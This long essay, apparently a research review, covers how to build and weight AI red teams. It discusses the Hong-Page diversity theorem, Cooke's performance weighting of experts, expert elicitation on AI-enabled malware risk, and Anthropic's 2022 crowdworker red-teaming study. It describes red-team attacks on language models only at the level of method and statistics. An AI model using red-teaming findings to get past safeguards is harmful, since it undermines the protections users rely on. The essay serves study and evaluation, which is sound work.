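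|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 12 | 20 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 20 | 10 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random teams did better because the best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. Doubling the team size roughly halved the gap, since the best 20 solvers were more varied than the best 10.

The solvers in this simulation were almost equally able. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so picking at random gave up very little ability. People who apply to join a red team probably differ much more in ability, as Nielsen's novices and double specialists did.

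### A small example, and what the theorem compares

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. Romaniega gives a small example that meets the theorem's assumptions. The example has four possible solutions, a to d, and three solvers, called X, Y and Z here.

| Starting point | Value | X stops at | Y stops at | Z stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
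| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

X is the best solver but gets stuck at b. Y can move from b to c, and X can then move from c to d, so X and Y together always reach the best solution. X can already make every move that Z can, so X and Z together still average 0.75. Y and Z have the same individual score, so a recruiter who looked only at scores could not tell that only Y would help X.

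In this example, Y and Z together can get from a to b to c, and they average 0.8125. These two weaker solvers therefore beat X, the strongest one, with no copies and no random selection. Romaniega is mistaken in writing that a group without X cannot outperform X here.

The theorem itself compares much stranger teams. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with dice. Her example has six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die, and kind 1 is the best. The first team comes from rolling the die 50 times and adding a solver of whichever kind comes up each time. It will almost certainly include all six kinds, and the theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six together find the best solution. The second team comes from rolling the die 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 of the resulting solvers, which will almost certainly all be copies of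 kind 1. Copies get stuck wherever the original does, so 50 of them are no better than one. The theorem also assumes that no single solver always finds the best solution, so the first team does better.

So the theorem's team of the best solvers is a single solver copied many times. Hong and Page call this an artefact of the simplified version they published, and say that in a more general version the best solvers are similar but not necessarily identical.

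### Whether a red team meets the assumptions

Hong and Page stated some of the theorem's assumptions, and Thompson and Romaniega pointed out others. Combining related ones gives a list of nine.

1. Everyone values solutions in the same way. Red teams don't meet this assumption, because testers disagree about severity just as usability evaluators do. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* raises a similar objection to models of science in which researchers with the same evidence always agree on which approach is better.
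2. There is one best solution, and no two solutions have the same value. A red team wants a long list of different failures, and several may matter equally. This is perhaps the worst mismatch, since a team that stopped after finding the single worst failure would have done only a small part of its job.
3. No solver ever makes a solution worse. This mostly holds for a red team, because a weak tester can't erase a colleague's find. She can file false reports, though, which take up the reviewers' time.
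4. A solver gains nothing from a second try. This is false for red teamers, who learn as they go and who may get a different reply to the same message. It was false even for the AI scanners in the previous section, which found different security flaws on different runs.
5. No solver working alone always finds the best solution. A red team almost certainly meets the equivalent condition, that no tester finds everything.
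6. Whenever a search gets stuck short of the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it. For a red team, this would mean that somebody among the possible recruits can find each failure. Nobody can check that in advance, and it is false if the whole pool shares a blind spot, as the AI models in *HoF-Bench* may have done.
7. One solver is better than all the others. This may be true of a pool of testers, but a company would struggle to identify the best one from a short trial.
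8. Solvers build on each other's work and stop only when all of them are stuck. Red teamers come close to this if they read each other's transcripts and have plenty of time. They don't if they work alone for a fixed number of hours.
9. The organisation can draw unlimited copies of each solver and make the team as large as it needs. No company can do this with people.

The theorem depends most on its sixth assumption, which, together with the third and eighth, guarantees that a large enough random team will succeed. Anyone who cites the theorem to show that a varied red team will have no shared blind spots is therefore assuming the conclusion. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) recommends groups of different AI models on the more careful grounds that what traps one might not trap another. How often that is true depends on the models and the task, so researchers have to measure it.

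### The dispute over the theorem

Supporters of diversity policies have used the Hong-Page result widely. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) report in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that it has featured in a presentation to NASA and in a US Supreme Court brief that supported diversity in the armed forces. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used it to argue that democracy makes better decisions than rule by experts. Holman, Berger and colleagues criticise this application in *Diversity and Democracy*.

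Thompson made four main objections in 2014. The theorem was false as stated, because solvers can move back and forth between tied solutions without improving anything. Ruling out ties repairs it, but she regarded the corrected theorem as trivial, since its assumptions already contain its conclusion. She also argued that it doesn't explain the simulation. Simulated solvers can look only 12 or 20 places ahead, so all of them may get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle, which violates the sixth assumption. Finally, she thought the random teams won because they were random, not because they were diverse. When she built teams as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

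Grim and colleagues describe the main replies. Page had already added a condition in 2007 that deals with ties. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that Thompson's other objections do not significantly undermine the way political theorists use the result. Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, answered the point about randomness in a separate 2019 paper, which showed that diverse teams beat random ones when diversity is measured in some other ways. Hong and Page's measure compares solvers' steps position by position, so it treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different even though they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly outperformed random ones.

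Thompson seems right about the theorem, which a company can't use to decide whom to hire. Her explanation of the simulation is less convincing, because the teams with the widest coverage did best. Random selection is therefore only a crude way for recruiters to get variety. Choosing people because they work differently should be better, if recruiters can tell how they work.

Hong and Page's work also still supports a more modest conclusion. Mayo-Wilson takes it to show that it isn't a conceptual truth that every good team consists of the best individuals, because this fails in one way of modelling problem solving. It does hold for some teams, such as a relay team, where a coach who wants to win picks the fastest runners.

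In a later critique, Romaniega objects that Hong and Page claim to compare 20 top scorers with 20 random applicants, but their theorem compares the single best applicant with a group large enough to beat that person. Their simulation, however, does compare a team of different top scorers with a random team. He also points out that the fourth and ninth assumptions imply that 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao would solve no more problems than one.

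Romaniega then proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity". In it, the diverse team has one member who makes a solution worse in one situation, and the search ends if two members undo each other's moves. The diverse team therefore sometimes stops early, while the able team always succeeds. He says the theorem has no social content and only shows how much such results depend on the choice of assumptions. It also fits red teams poorly, because one tester's mistake doesn't stop the others from searching.

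*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show if or when it does. By contrast, Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics were wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

Other researchers have studied different tasks. Duijf, in *Diversity and ability*, studies small groups that discuss yes-or-no questions, and *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (2025) examines the exact conditions under which diversity beats ability when an opinion leader influences the voters. These models resemble recognizing failures more closely than eliciting them, since a group that reviews an output has to decide whether it counts as a failure.

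### When the best performers win

Grim and colleagues repeated the original simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 different circles, and the random team won on 97.6% of them. But they doubted that the top scorers were experts, because a real expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind. On a circle of random values, a solver does well because its steps happen to suit that circle, so its score doesn't predict how it will do on another.

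To model expertise, they made the values change gradually from one point to the next by setting random values at intervals and joining them with straight lines. They called the average interval the smoothing factor. On these smoothed circles, the same solvers tended to do well from one circle to the next. Most of those solvers had a step of 1, which can climb any slope, and many also had a step of 12, which can jump across a valley. When the smoothing factor was above about 4, the team of top scorers slightly outperformed the random team. At a factor of 6, the top scorers averaged 0.760 and the random team 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

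At a smoothing factor of 8, the random team regained the lead when solvers could have steps of up to 24. Making the teams larger also helped it, as did letting all the members search at once from the same point and continue from the best result. Teams that mixed top scorers with random solvers did better in many respects than teams of either kind alone.

So it matters for a red team whether skill carries over from one model to another. If the people who find many failures in one model also find many in the next, their scores measure expertise, and a company with a small team has good reason to hire by score. If high scorers mostly hit on a trick that happened to work, the ten best may all know the same trick. A company could check by having the same applicants attack two models and comparing their scores. Testers can work at the same time and choose from a huge number of approaches, and both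 conditions favoured variety in the simulations. But people attacking a language model differ so much from solvers on a circle that this is only a weak reason to expect the same result.

### Cognitive and identity diversity

Hong and Page's solvers differ only in how they represent a problem and search for solutions. This is cognitive diversity, which they call functional diversity. Identity diversity means differences in nationality, ethnicity, gender, age and the like. They also include training and expertise in identity diversity, which makes sense because these are only clues to how somebody thinks.

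They find it plausible that race, geography, gender and experience influence how people approach problems, but their model contains none of these. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. The theorem therefore supports recruiting from more countries only if separate evidence shows that testers from different countries search differently.

A study could provide such evidence by comparing pairs of testers from different countries with pairs from the same country, on the same model and with equal skill, time and tools. If the findings of testers in mixed pairs overlapped less and those pairs also found more failures in total, country would be a useful guide to cognitive diversity.

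Researchers can also measure cognitive diversity directly. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) found that groups with more varied initial answers improved more through discussion. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared the effects of model types and first answers in groups of AI models. Mixing model types improved the groups' results on one measure and worsened them on another, mainly because it produced more distinct first answers. After the researchers controlled for those answers, the number of model types made no further difference.

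A company could try something similar before hiring by asking applicants to independently list the first 20 things they would test. If applicants from ten countries wrote nearly the same list, their different nationalities would add little to the search. They might still recognise different failures, which the company could check by showing them all the same outputs.

Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing*, came close to making the comparison of pairs, using reviews of about 5,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. They looked for papers where one pair of reviewers shared a trait and another pair differed in it. They then compared how much each pair's reviews covered and how much those reviews repeated each other, adjusting for the reviewers' expertise and other traits.

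| Reviewers who differed in | Coverage | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Research topic | More of the paper's content | Less |
| Seniority | Slightly more review criteria, such as originality and clarity | Less |
| Co-author network | Slightly more review criteria | Less |
| Organisation | No detectable effect | Less |
| Region of the world | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Goyal and colleagues' estimates for region were close to zero. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because they had 1,432 usable papers for that comparison, more than for any other trait. The result counts against the idea that people from different regions will generally notice different things.

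The study is much weaker evidence about harms that depend on language or culture. The reviewers all worked in the same field and were judging technical papers, and the data gave their location, which may not be where they grew up. The study measured coverage by how similar the reviews were to the paper's abstract, or by how many criteria the reviewers mentioned, not by how many of the paper's errors they found.

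Evidence from other fields is also inconsistent. *The Diversity Gap* describes the results of quantitative studies on whether diversity improves knowledge as sometimes positive, often null and in some cases negative.

### Ten countries or ten trades

A company can't use either theorem to choose between two red teams that are both nominally diverse. For example, one team might have ten people from ten countries who have all had the same security training. The other might have ten people from one of those countries who work in ten different trades, including security.

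Suppose the model has 28 equally important failures. Ten are technical, and only somebody with security training can find them. Another nine each require knowledge of one of the other nine trades, and the last nine each require knowledge of one of the other nine countries. If all the testers found everything they were equipped to find, each team would find 19 failures. The ten-country team would miss the nine that require another trade, such as nursing or law, and the ten-trade team would miss the nine that require knowledge of another country.

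If each tester now has a 50% chance of finding each failure that they are equipped to find, the ten-country team finds about 14.5 failures on average and the ten-trade team finds 9.5. The ten-country team does better because all ten of its members look for the technical failures, while only one member of the ten-trade team does. Shared training is therefore useful when failures are hard to find. But the ten-country team has this advantage only if its members use what they know about their countries. If they all test in English with the methods from their security course, they may find only the ten technical failures, barely more than the ten-trade team's average of 9.5.

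A company may not have to choose between a team from many countries and a team from many trades. Ten people from ten countries who also worked in ten trades would find 14 failures on average, almost as many as the ten-country team, and would have some chance of finding each failure.

These numbers are invented, and the real answer depends on the model's failures. Goyal and colleagues' results support recruiting from different trades when the task is to assess technical work. Roya Pakzad's experience of testing GPT-4 in Farsi supports recruiting from different countries when the failures occur in other languages. An experiment could separate the two effects by comparing four kinds of team, matched for skill. The members of a team would share both a country and a trade, differ only in country, differ only in trade, or differ in both. Every team would attack a model with planted failures of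 each type. If the teams that differed only in country found no more failures than the teams that differed in neither, recruiting from more countries would not have helped to find them.

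## Weighting experts by tested accuracy

When a company asks its testers for numbers, such as how often an attack would succeed, the average is sure to be accurate only if the individual answers are. The company could therefore find out who estimates well and give those people more weight. Researchers have done this for decades in studies of volcanoes, nuclear accidents and food-borne disease, using structured expert judgment, a family of formal methods for questioning experts about uncertain quantities and combining their answers. One of these methods, the classical model, weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology introduced it in the late 1980s. Weighting experts this way is called performance weighting, as opposed to equal weighting, in which everyone counts the same.

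### Scoring an expert's ranges

The organisers of a classical-model study ask experts two kinds of question. Some are the questions the organisers want answered but can't answer from existing data. The others are calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives three numbers instead of one best guess. A tester asked how many of 100 attempts by novices would get past a safeguard might say 30, 50 and 70. She means there is a 5% chance the true number is 30 or lower, a 50% chance it is 50 or lower, and a 95% chance it is 70 or lower. These three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If her probabilities are right, the true answers to 20 calibration questions should split about 1, 9, 9 and 1 across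 the intervals.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains how to score the actual split. With $N$ questions, $s_i$ as the share of true answers that fell in interval $i$, and $p_i$ as the share expected there, the organisers calculate

$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

For an expert whose probabilities are right, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Her statistical accuracy score is the p-value, the chance that such an expert would get a split at least this far from the expected one through bad luck. Here are some results for 20 questions:

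| Split of the true answers | What it suggests | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 9 / 9 / 1 | Exactly as expected | 0 | 1 |
| 2 / 8 / 8 / 2 | Slightly overconfident | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0 / 10 / 10 / 0 | Perhaps too cautious | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 0 / 4 / 12 / 4 | Guesses too low | 11.5 | 0.009 |
| 5 / 5 / 5 / 5 | Very overconfident | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

In the last row each share is 0.25, so the statistic is 40 × (0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln 0.556), or about 20.4. Half of the true answers fell outside the expert's ranges, though the expert expected only a tenth to do so. The cautious expert in the third row scores far better because even a perfectly calibrated expert has a 12% chance that all 20 answers fall inside her ranges.

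An expert could score well on accuracy with ranges too wide to be useful, so the classical model adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It compares the expert's distribution with a flat one over all the plausible answers. If $g_i$ is the fraction of the plausible range that lies in interval $i$, the score for one question is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/g_i)$. On a range from 0 to 100, the tester who said 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Answers of 40, 50 and 60 would have scored 1.15. The score doesn't depend on the true answer, so anyone can raise it by giving narrower ranges.

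### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is her accuracy score multiplied by her average information score, or zero if her accuracy falls below a cut-off. For example, a tester whose answers split 2/8/8/2 and whose information score averages 0.55 has a weight of 0.34. A tester with a 5/5/5/5 split and narrower ranges, whose information score averages 1.15, has a weight of 0.00016, about 2,000 times smaller. In practice, accuracy largely determines the weight, and information matters mainly between experts of similar accuracy.

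The cut-off is meant to encourage honesty, because with it an expert who answers many questions can expect the highest weight by giving the ranges she really believes. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't specify its value, so analysts choose the one that makes the combined answer score best on the calibration questions. This often leaves some good experts with no weight. Cooke says these experts are not "rejected", because a smaller group already captures what they contributed.

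The analysts then average the experts' weighted distributions. Averaging the quantiles instead would be a mistake. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for Salmonella. The correct number was 200, but the average of the experts' median estimates was 533. Combining the experts' full probability distributions instead gave medians close to 200, with or without performance weights. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, gives another reason to avoid averaging best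 guesses. Experts' errors are sometimes so large that the average may never converge, however many guesses it includes.

### Testing the weights on new questions

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with between 4 and 21 experts. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them. That was an easy test, because the analysts had set the weights using the same questions they tested them on. A proper test needs the answers to the questions of interest, but those answers rarely become known.

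Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the remaining 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting now did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. But its average advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

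Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the studies. Its average accuracy score on the held-out questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54, but it won because its ranges were narrower. This is a real benefit, since doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. Still, a company that mainly wants to avoid unpleasant surprises might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of equal weighting.

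Most of the improvement in best guesses came from combining the experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians. Cooke and colleagues found that errors from averaging medians were 1.65 times as large as errors from performance-weighted distributions, and 1.46 times as large as errors from equally weighted ones. Errors from equal weighting were therefore only about 13% larger than those from performance weighting, even though the comparison favoured performance weighting by testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. A company can get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and combining them into an equally weighted distribution, without writing calibration questions.

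The best-known doubts came from the decision analyst Robert Clemen. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), he asked whether the weights give experts a reason to answer each question honestly, and whether they work on questions outside the calibration set. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked them on the missing question. Performance weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

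In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against the weights, because it favours the experts who got that question wrong. He and Colson later illustrated this with a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and the other at 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast becomes 68% heads, which gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. Whichever toss is left out, the forecast gives its actual result a 32% chance.

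| Analysis | Questions held out | Performance weighting won |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half at a time | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 studies, including those 33 |

Cooke's 26 comparisons came from 13 studies, with each half of a study used to predict the other, so they are not fully independent. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in an analysis of 28 studies, but not in another of 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng's figures differ from those produced by the standard software. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote several of the favourable analyses, but the data are public and the later results are consistent. Performance weighting seems to produce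 modestly better combined scores in most studies.

Part of the reason is that experts differ in ability by more than luck can explain. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each study. Shuffling wouldn't matter if the differences were only luck, but it lowers the average accuracy of a panel with a few consistently good experts, because everybody then receives some of the bad answers. The real panel's average was above 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

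Individual experts' weights are much less reliable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of leaving out three questions. Only eight experts ever received any weight. For seven of them, it ranged from zero to 100%, so a slightly different test could have let a different expert determine the whole combined answer.

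### Status and accuracy

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) examined whether a CV reveals who estimates well. If it did, testing would be unnecessary. The study involved 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly described their careers, then rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about the workshop's subject. They answered five to ten factual questions, in most cases discussed their answers as a group, and then answered again in private.

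Participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in groups of near strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction. More experienced people got higher ratings. But these ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any workshop, in either round.

This doesn't prove that status is worthless, because with only 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant. In nine of the twelve correlations, higher-status experts tended to be more accurate. The average correlation across workshops, weighted by number of participants, is about 0.18 in each round, so status would account for only about 3% of the differences in accuracy. A recruiter who chose experts by status would do slightly better than chance at best.

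Discussion helped more. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops after participants compared answers, and the group's average was usually at least as accurate as the answers of its most respected member. Only one of the 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their estimates, which suggests that experts may be less reluctant to take tests than organisers fear.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes similar results for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Academic title, age, type of employer and nationality made no clear difference to accuracy or calibration. The 54 people who had published at least one technical report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who had not. Cooke has since written in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue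 ribbons".

These studies compare people who already work on the subject with each other. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally estimate facts in their field better than laypeople do, and Nielsen's usability specialists found many more problems than his novices. A company that wants estimates about pathogens should still ask biologists, but it has little reason to prefer famous ones.

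### Why the weights should not decide what gets read

A tester with the 5/5/5/5 record may still be the only one to find a failure. Her poor calibration is a reason for the company to distrust her estimate of how often the failure would happen, but not to ignore her transcript.

Selecting testers by calibration could make a red team much worse at finding failures. In the data of Cooke and colleagues, about three-quarters of the experts had accuracy scores below 5%. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, likewise report that fewer than a third of the experts in their 33 studies were statistically accurate. Suppose a company has 20 testers, each with a 20% chance of finding any given failure, and keeps only the five who are well calibrated. If calibration has nothing to do with skill at searching, the team's chance of finding each failure drops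 from about 99% to 67%. If only one of the 20 could find a particular failure, there is a three in four chance that the smaller team can't find it.

Cooke's defence of giving some experts no weight doesn't apply to red teams, because a smaller group's list may lack failures that the other experts found. Performance weighting had its largest advantage over equal weighting in studies where one expert received all the weight, which would be the worst arrangement for a red team.

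Calibration is also a poor guide to whose reports a reviewer should read first. In his reply to Clemen, Cooke compares two imaginary forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days when she says 5%, and so on. The second says between 5% and 45% on the 500 dry days and between 55% and 95% on the 500 wet ones. Cooke uses the example to criticise a common scoring rule, which ranks the second forecaster first even though her percentages are wrong. But anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella would prefer her, because it rains whenever she gives a chance above 50%. In the same way, a tester might overstate the probability of every harm and still rank the real dangers highest.

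Performance weighting is better suited to the work that follows discovery. Once the company has confirmed a failure, it may need to know how many users will run into it, how much an attacker would gain or how much damage would follow. These are uncertain quantities that several people can estimate, and a tester who found nothing may estimate them well. (Severity ratings raise further problems, which a later section covers.)

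### Expert panels on AI risk

Several groups have recently used structured expert judgment to assess AI risks. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware against a large company. The study followed the IDEA protocol, in which participants investigate a question and make an estimate alone, discuss it, and then estimate again before the organisers aggregate the answers.

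The experts looked at five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty from a benchmark called Cybench. For each one, they estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve. The organisers told them to start from a 25% chance without a model, which was professional forecasters' estimate. The average estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the benchmark.

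These averages depended heavily on who took part. The organisers invited twenty people and seven finished. Two of the seven had misunderstood the question, so their answers were excluded. Participants worked in two groups. For a task that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the three remaining members of group A gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in group B both gave 33%. Group A thought that a model this capable would make up for criminals' lack of technical skill, while group B thought that performance on tidy exercises was weak evidence of ability to do the messy work of building real malware.

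The overall average for that task was about 48%, a figure nobody on the panel believed. The organisers had spread employers and sectors across the groups, so the split doesn't simply reflect where people worked. On the first and easiest task, nearly everyone in both groups had started between 25% and 35%. The gap may have opened because the harder tasks exposed a real disagreement, or because discussion led each group to a shared view. Calibration questions could have given some evidence about which group to believe. But if the experts had been as poorly calibrated as Cooke's, only one or two of the seven would have passed.

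*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more careful version of this process. Experts receive simple calibration exercises and advice on forecasting, and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) question their reasoning. Such exercises can teach experts to give wider ranges, which is a different use from setting experts' weights.

A related study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compares each expert with the rest of the panel. An expert does well on this measure if her ranges are wider on the questions where she is further from the consensus. The measure can reveal careless answers, and the study found some. One expert gave the same estimates for every task, however hard, and another gave a figure three times lower than the baseline experts were supposed to start from. But agreement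 with a panel isn't accuracy, as the study acknowledges, and an expert who is confidently right when the rest of the panel is wrong will score badly.

The largest recent panel, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is much broader, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They answered in three rounds between September and November 2025 under the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the average expert saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

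The panel was less varied than its number of countries suggests, since 79% of its members came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Members were chosen by credentials, which meant at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. They rated the severity only of risks in which they considered themselves expert. Saeri and colleagues point out that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. They chose specialists over proven forecasters because the risks are technical, and they describe the averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

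The panel's figures can be partly tested in September 2030. Taken at face value, they mean that an average of at least 1.8 of those 18 kinds of risk should produce a catastrophe by then, even if the catastrophes tend to happen together. If none occurs, the panel will look too pessimistic, but the evidence will be weak because governments may add safeguards in the meantime and many of the risks could share a few causes.

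### Calibration questions for AI harms

A company that wanted to weight its testers' estimates would need questions with definite answers that the testers do not already know. Burgman and colleagues suggest using unpublished data and past cases, and Cooke and colleagues advise using measurements similar to those that can't be made. AI companies have plenty of both. The refusal rate that SecureBio measured in its test version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have been a good one to ask about, because anyone who relied on earlier models would have guessed far too high.

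Experts' accuracy is harder to test on harms that depend on judgment, because no measurement can settle how demeaning a reply is. A company could ask experts to estimate what share of 200 readers from the group concerned would call the reply demeaning, and then survey those readers. The survey gives an answer to check the estimates against, but it assumes that the readers' opinions are the right standard.

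Accuracy is even harder to test for catastrophes, because twenty questions can show that someone's 90% ranges are too narrow but not whether she can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against the truth "a key unresolved challenge". It also describes a shortage of people who understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) examines one proposed remedy, which is to simulate the experts with language models. It mentions an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and tended to be more positive. Simulated experts would need calibration questions as much as human experts do.

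A tester who does well on known harms may do badly on new ones. The tests that support the classical model do not rule this out, because analysts split each study's questions without regard to subject. These tests show that someone who is accurate on one volcano question is likely to be accurate on another, but they do not show that she would be accurate about an unfamiliar kind of eruption.

Forecasts of AI progress give a reason to doubt this kind of weighting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected predictions of scores on AI benchmarks. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and one group of superforecasters underestimated it the most. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters'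 predictions were still too low, so their good records on world events had not carried over to AI. When everyone errs in the same direction, weighting can only favor the people who err least. According to the review, how to turn records on short-term questions into weights for long-term ones is an open problem.

A company could study this directly by grouping its calibration questions by subject. It might set the weights with questions about cyberattacks and test them on questions about biology, or set them with one model and test them on its successor. If equal weighting did just as well on the new subject, the weights would be useful only for harms like those the company already knew about. (Planted failures would not answer this, because finding a failure and estimating its consequences are different skills.)

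### Who writes the questions

Burgman and colleagues argue that the people who need the facts should set the tests, with questions like the ones the experts will have to answer. For a red team, the people who need the facts would usually be the developer's staff, who have already chosen which risks to test. If they write 18 questions about biology and hacking and two about abuse in Swahili, the test will favour the specialists they were already inclined to recruit.

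The classical model offers some protection against this. A Swahili-speaking tester who knows little biology can still get a high accuracy score if she admits her ignorance by giving wide ranges. Her information score would be lower, which might halve her weight, whereas serious overconfidence would cut it by a factor of thousands. Cooke also describes a version in which each expert's weight on a question depends on how wide her ranges are, so she would count for more on the subjects she knows. But this works only if people recognise what they don't know, and most of Cooke's experts were poorly calibrated even in their own fields.

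The developer also has an interest in the result. If it mostly picks questions about past harms that turned out smaller than people feared, testers who expect little harm will score best, and their optimistic estimates will get the most weight for the new model. An outside body could write a second set of questions without seeing the first. If the two sets produced very different weights for the same testers, the developer would do better to weight the testers equally.

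## What experts and non-experts find

Professional status is a poor guide to how accurately people estimate, but recruiters might still be right to choose red teamers by their credentials. Finding failures is a different task, and someone with a chemistry doctorate or ten years in computer security may well find failures that others miss. If so, this would support the premise that what testers find depends on the traits recruiters select for.

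A tester with a credential may know how to provoke failures in her field, be able to judge whether an output is really a failure, or just have learned her profession's view of which risks matter. Knowing how to provoke or judge failures makes a team better, but a shared view of risk can make it worse, because everyone may then look in the same places. Most studies of red teams don't distinguish among these, so a finding that "experts do better" can mean different things.

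### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise in which Anthropic asked for no credentials. The company hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, who made 38,961 attacks. Each attack was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. Workers reported success about 35% of the time.

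Anthropic mainly wanted to compare models, so it assigned workers at random to models of three sizes and four types. Only the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew. The hardest models to attack wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful, though they often resisted attacks by being evasive.

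About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everybody else. The team was therefore much smaller in practice than its headcount. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful replies, and found that some were particularly effective. Anthropic had not selected the workers for expertise, so a recruiter might not have been able to identify the effective ones from their CVs. This supports the sceptical view that much of the variation between testers comes from skill or persistence.

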